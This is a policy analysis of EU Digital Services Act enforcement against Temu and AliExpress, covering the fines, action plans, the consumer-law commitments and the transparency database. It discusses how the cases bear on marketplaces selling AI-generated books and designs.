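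The Commission could investigate generated products in the same way, for example by buying a hundred foraging guides at €15 each and paying mycologists to read them. A charger that fails a test may break a legal safety standard, but there is no such standard for the contents of a book. A guide that confused two mushrooms would be evidence of a risk to public health, which Article 34 also covers, but the guide would not necessarily be illegal. Mystery shopping would work better for printed shirts, because a film studio can confirm whether it licensed the design.

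### What Temu has to change

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its action plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures. Temu will analyse the risks on its own platform and use reliable metrics to see whether its efforts reduce them. It will also study the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommender systems, and how sellers use its features to promote illegal items.

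All five measures are about understanding the problem better, and none sets a number of products that Temu must check or remove, because the May decision concerned only the risk assessment. The metrics could still be valuable, since very large platforms must publish their assessments. If Temu reports how often shoppers see illegal products, outsiders can track that figure from year to year.

Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to carry out the plan. It also has to write an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports Temu's reply that it has changed its approach to risk assessment since the duty first applied to it in 2024. The reply has some merit, because the Commission's criticisms are mainly about a document from that year, but the Commission also considered an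 interim assessment from 2025 before it decided on the fine.

Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu under Article 35, the duty to reduce risks. These findings relate much more directly to what Temu sells. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists weak product checks, weak content moderation and ineffective penalties for traders.

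According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu asks for safety test reports on very few products and often does not read those it receives. It classifies toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritize them in physical checks. Its moderators look mainly at the text and pictures in a listing, and their number has not kept pace with the growth in listings. When Temu closes a store, the trader can keep selling through other stores.

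Three of these criticisms would matter a great deal for generated products if the Commission confirms them:

- **Growth:** If checks have to keep up with listings, a marketplace where AI triples the number of new titles has to expand its checks too. Reimers and Waldfogel found that monthly ebook releases at Amazon rose about that much.
- **Content:** A foraging guide can have an accurate listing and a deadly error on page 40. Amazon holds the full text of every ebook it sells, so it can inspect the product more easily than Temu can inspect a toy in a seller's warehouse.
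- **Traders:** A seller like "John Crane Miller" can give up one name and publish under another. Penalties that follow the person behind the account would hurt him more than the removal of his books.

The findings are not final, and Temu can still examine the Commission's file and respond. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, notes that the Commission published no percentages, counts or reference periods. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission describes Temu's behaviour before or after the May fine.

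### AliExpress and Shein

AliExpress, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, received the larger fine because its case was broader. The Commission opened the case on 14 March 2024. On 18 June 2025, it accepted commitments from AliExpress on most of its concerns, including the handling of notices and the transparency of advertising and recommendations. The same day, it issued preliminary findings on the remaining concerns, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* identifies as breaches of Articles 34 and 35. The Commission fined AliExpress for both breaches on 20 July 2026.

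*La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* gives the Commission's reasons for fining AliExpress €550 million. AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough moderators for their workload. Illegal products stayed online for several weeks even after AliExpress had detected them, and shops it had penalised remained active. In the Commission's own tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to consumers before effectively removing them.

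Sellers also avoided checks by listing products in the wrong category. If a marketplace checked only its health books, someone could similarly list a generated foraging guide under travel. AliExpress required sellers of branded goods to prove that they had authorisation, but the system was understaffed and sellers easily got around it.

AliExpress had measured its moderation with a single indicator, and the Commission objected that this did not show how well the company stopped illegal products from returning in similar forms. The objection is especially relevant to generated designs, because sellers can generate new versions of those that are removed. A marketplace could remove every reported picture of a film character within an hour and still have just as many on sale. A useful indicator would have to count the new versions as a return of the removed design.

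In the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that "scale is not an excuse" for marketplaces. A marketplace could therefore expect little sympathy if it argued that AI had produced too many listings to handle.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal, but in its statement in *AliExpress hit with $812 million fine from EU* (The Straits Times, 2026), AliExpress says only that it is considering its options. The company's action plan was due on 20 October, and the Commission expected to decide on it in December.

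The decision to fine AliExpress does not determine whether individual listings infringed a trademark or other right, according to IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress EUR550 million over illegal product risks* (2026). A brand owner could cite it as evidence that AliExpress's controls were weak, but would still have to bring a separate claim to get any money.

The European Commission is also investigating Shein, best known for cheap clothes, over illegal products. García Ropero (2026), in *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones*, put the company's possible fines across all its European cases at up to €3.8 billion, the largest of them in the DSA case. The consumer federation BEUC was still urging the Commission to finish that investigation in November 2026.

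By July 2026, the Commission had not fined Amazon, the most important marketplace for generated books, under the DSA. Jahangir (2026), in *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*, counts three DSA fines by then, the first against the social network X. BEUC, a consumer federation that wants stricter enforcement, argues in *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step* that Amazon, Shein and AliExpress also do too little about products that break EU rules, but its view of Amazon is not an official finding.

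### How large and how fast were the fines?

The table compares the two fines and shows each as a share of the DSA's maximum, which is 6% of worldwide yearly turnover. The last row is a rough estimate based on the revenue of each marketplace's parent company, about $54 billion for PDD Holdings in 2024 and about $137 billion for Alibaba in the year to March 2025.

| | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|
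| Proceedings opened | 31 October 2024 | 14 March 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Fine | 28 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Time from opening to fine | 19 months | 28 months |
| Amount | €200 million | €550 million |
| European users in 2025 | 130 million | 193 million |
| Fine per European user | €1.54 | €2.85 |
| Share of the maximum | About 7% | 7–8% |

The fines would be a larger share of the maximum if the Commission counted only part of each group's turnover. Temu's fine would equal the maximum for a company with a turnover of €3.3 billion. Based on the parent companies' turnover, both fines are slightly less than a tenth of the maximum, which was the share used in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to pay for better screening.

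Later fines may be higher. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was new, and that reason will weaken each year. The fine also covered behaviour that lasted at least until June 2025, so a company that waits for preliminary findings before improving its checks could be fined for the delay.

Under Article 76, the Commission can impose periodic penalties on a company that ignores a decision, of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a group with PDD's 2024 revenue, that would be up to about $7.4 million a day. At that rate, the total would exceed Temu's original fine in about a month. Temu owes the €200 million fine whether or not it improves, so the periodic penalties give it a stronger reason to carry out its action plan.

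The EU cases were slow, but the US product-safety case against Amazon took more than five years. This comparison makes the EU look slightly better than it should, because it excludes the time any appeal would take.

### National authorities

National authorities enforce much of EU consumer law and can work together when a marketplace breaks it in several countries. In November 2024, their network and the Commission notified Temu of practices that misled or pressured buyers. Belgium, Germany and Ireland led the action, and the network accepted Temu's commitments on 26 November 2026. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) reports that Temu will end fake discounts, stop forcing people to play games such as "spin the wheel", and process refunds within 14 days.

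Temu also promised to check reviews with a fake-review detector before publishing them. AI now makes fake reviews easy to write in bulk, so this could help buyers of generated products as well as other goods. Honest reviews are one of the few warnings available to someone buying a generated book from an unknown author. But the detector does not check the book itself, and a genuine buyer can give a foraging guide five stars before using it.

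If Temu breaks these commitments, national authorities can fine it 4% or more of its yearly turnover in the countries concerned, without first having to show a systemic risk. This makes consumer law a more direct way to deal with a marketplace that misleads buyers, for example by presenting generated paintings as handmade. It would not help an imitated author whose buyers know what they are buying.

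### What the removal database can show

The EU also collects data on individual removals, which could show how often marketplaces act between these large cases. Article 24 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to send the Commission the reasons they give for each restriction, and the Commission publishes them in the DSA Transparency Database. Each entry includes the ground for the decision and whether the platform used automated tools. Anyone can therefore count how many products a marketplace says it removed as counterfeits and how many of those decisions it says it automated.

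The database entries, like the removal figures that eBay and Etsy publish, cannot show how many illegal products a marketplace missed. They also do not reliably show how many of the removed products were machine-generated. The database has a label for synthetic media, but a marketplace can remove a shirt for copying a film character without finding out whether a person or a machine drew it. If the marketplace files the shirt under products and trademark infringement, a search for synthetic media will not find it.

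Removals under a marketplace's own AI rules would be easier to find. If Amazon removed an ebook because the author had not declared AI text, and cited that rule in its explanation, researchers could track the number of such entries over time. They might then be able to test whether Amazon began seriously enforcing the rule in April 2026, as companies selling services to authors claim.

Researchers should still be careful with the data, because the platforms write the entries themselves. In its audit, KPMG faulted the reasons Amazon gives for restrictions, which could make Amazon's entries less reliable.

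### Real leverage or late paperwork?

Temu's first fine fits the description of late paperwork fairly well. In mid-2026, the Commission fined Temu for its 2024 risk assessment, and the plan the Commission accepted will produce a better assessment in early 2027. During that time, a parent could have bought one of the unsafe baby toys, used it and thrown it away. She gets no refund or warning about the toy from the fine. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's order against Amazon was much slower, but it dealt with identified products and the people who had bought them.

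The AliExpress fine concerned more than paperwork, because it also covered weeks of delay in removing illegal products and penalties that did not stop sellers. The second Temu case is about similar failures. In both cases, the Commission could compare what the company wrote about its risks with what testers or officials found in its store. US agencies can also demand documents and test products, but no general US law requires a marketplace to assess the risks of its whole service. The FTC's case against Temu therefore dealt with missing seller details and reporting tools, while the Commission could examine whether Temu's checks worked.

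The law firm Slaughter and May's complaint about "self-incrimination" has some merit here, since Temu's own risk assessment was central to the case against it. A marketplace might respond by writing as little as possible about the problems it knows of. But that is risky too, because Temu got into trouble for writing too little about its own store in the assessment.

The Commission does not appear to have used this leverage over generated products in the Temu and AliExpress cases. It could start by asking Amazon why its 2025 assessment does not mention generated books for sale, and what Amazon knows about complaints from readers and from the people those books describe. A request for information would require far fewer resources than a full investigation and could lead Amazon to examine the problem before its next assessment.

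It is too early to know whether the fines have made either marketplace safer. As EconoTimes notes, the acceptance of Temu's plan does not show that the company has carried it out or that shoppers see fewer illegal products. The most convincing test would be for the Commission to repeat its mystery shopping with the same kinds of chargers and toys, chosen in the same way, and publish the failure rates from both rounds. If the failure rate fell sharply on Temu but not on marketplaces the Commission had not acted against, that would be good evidence that the case had worked.
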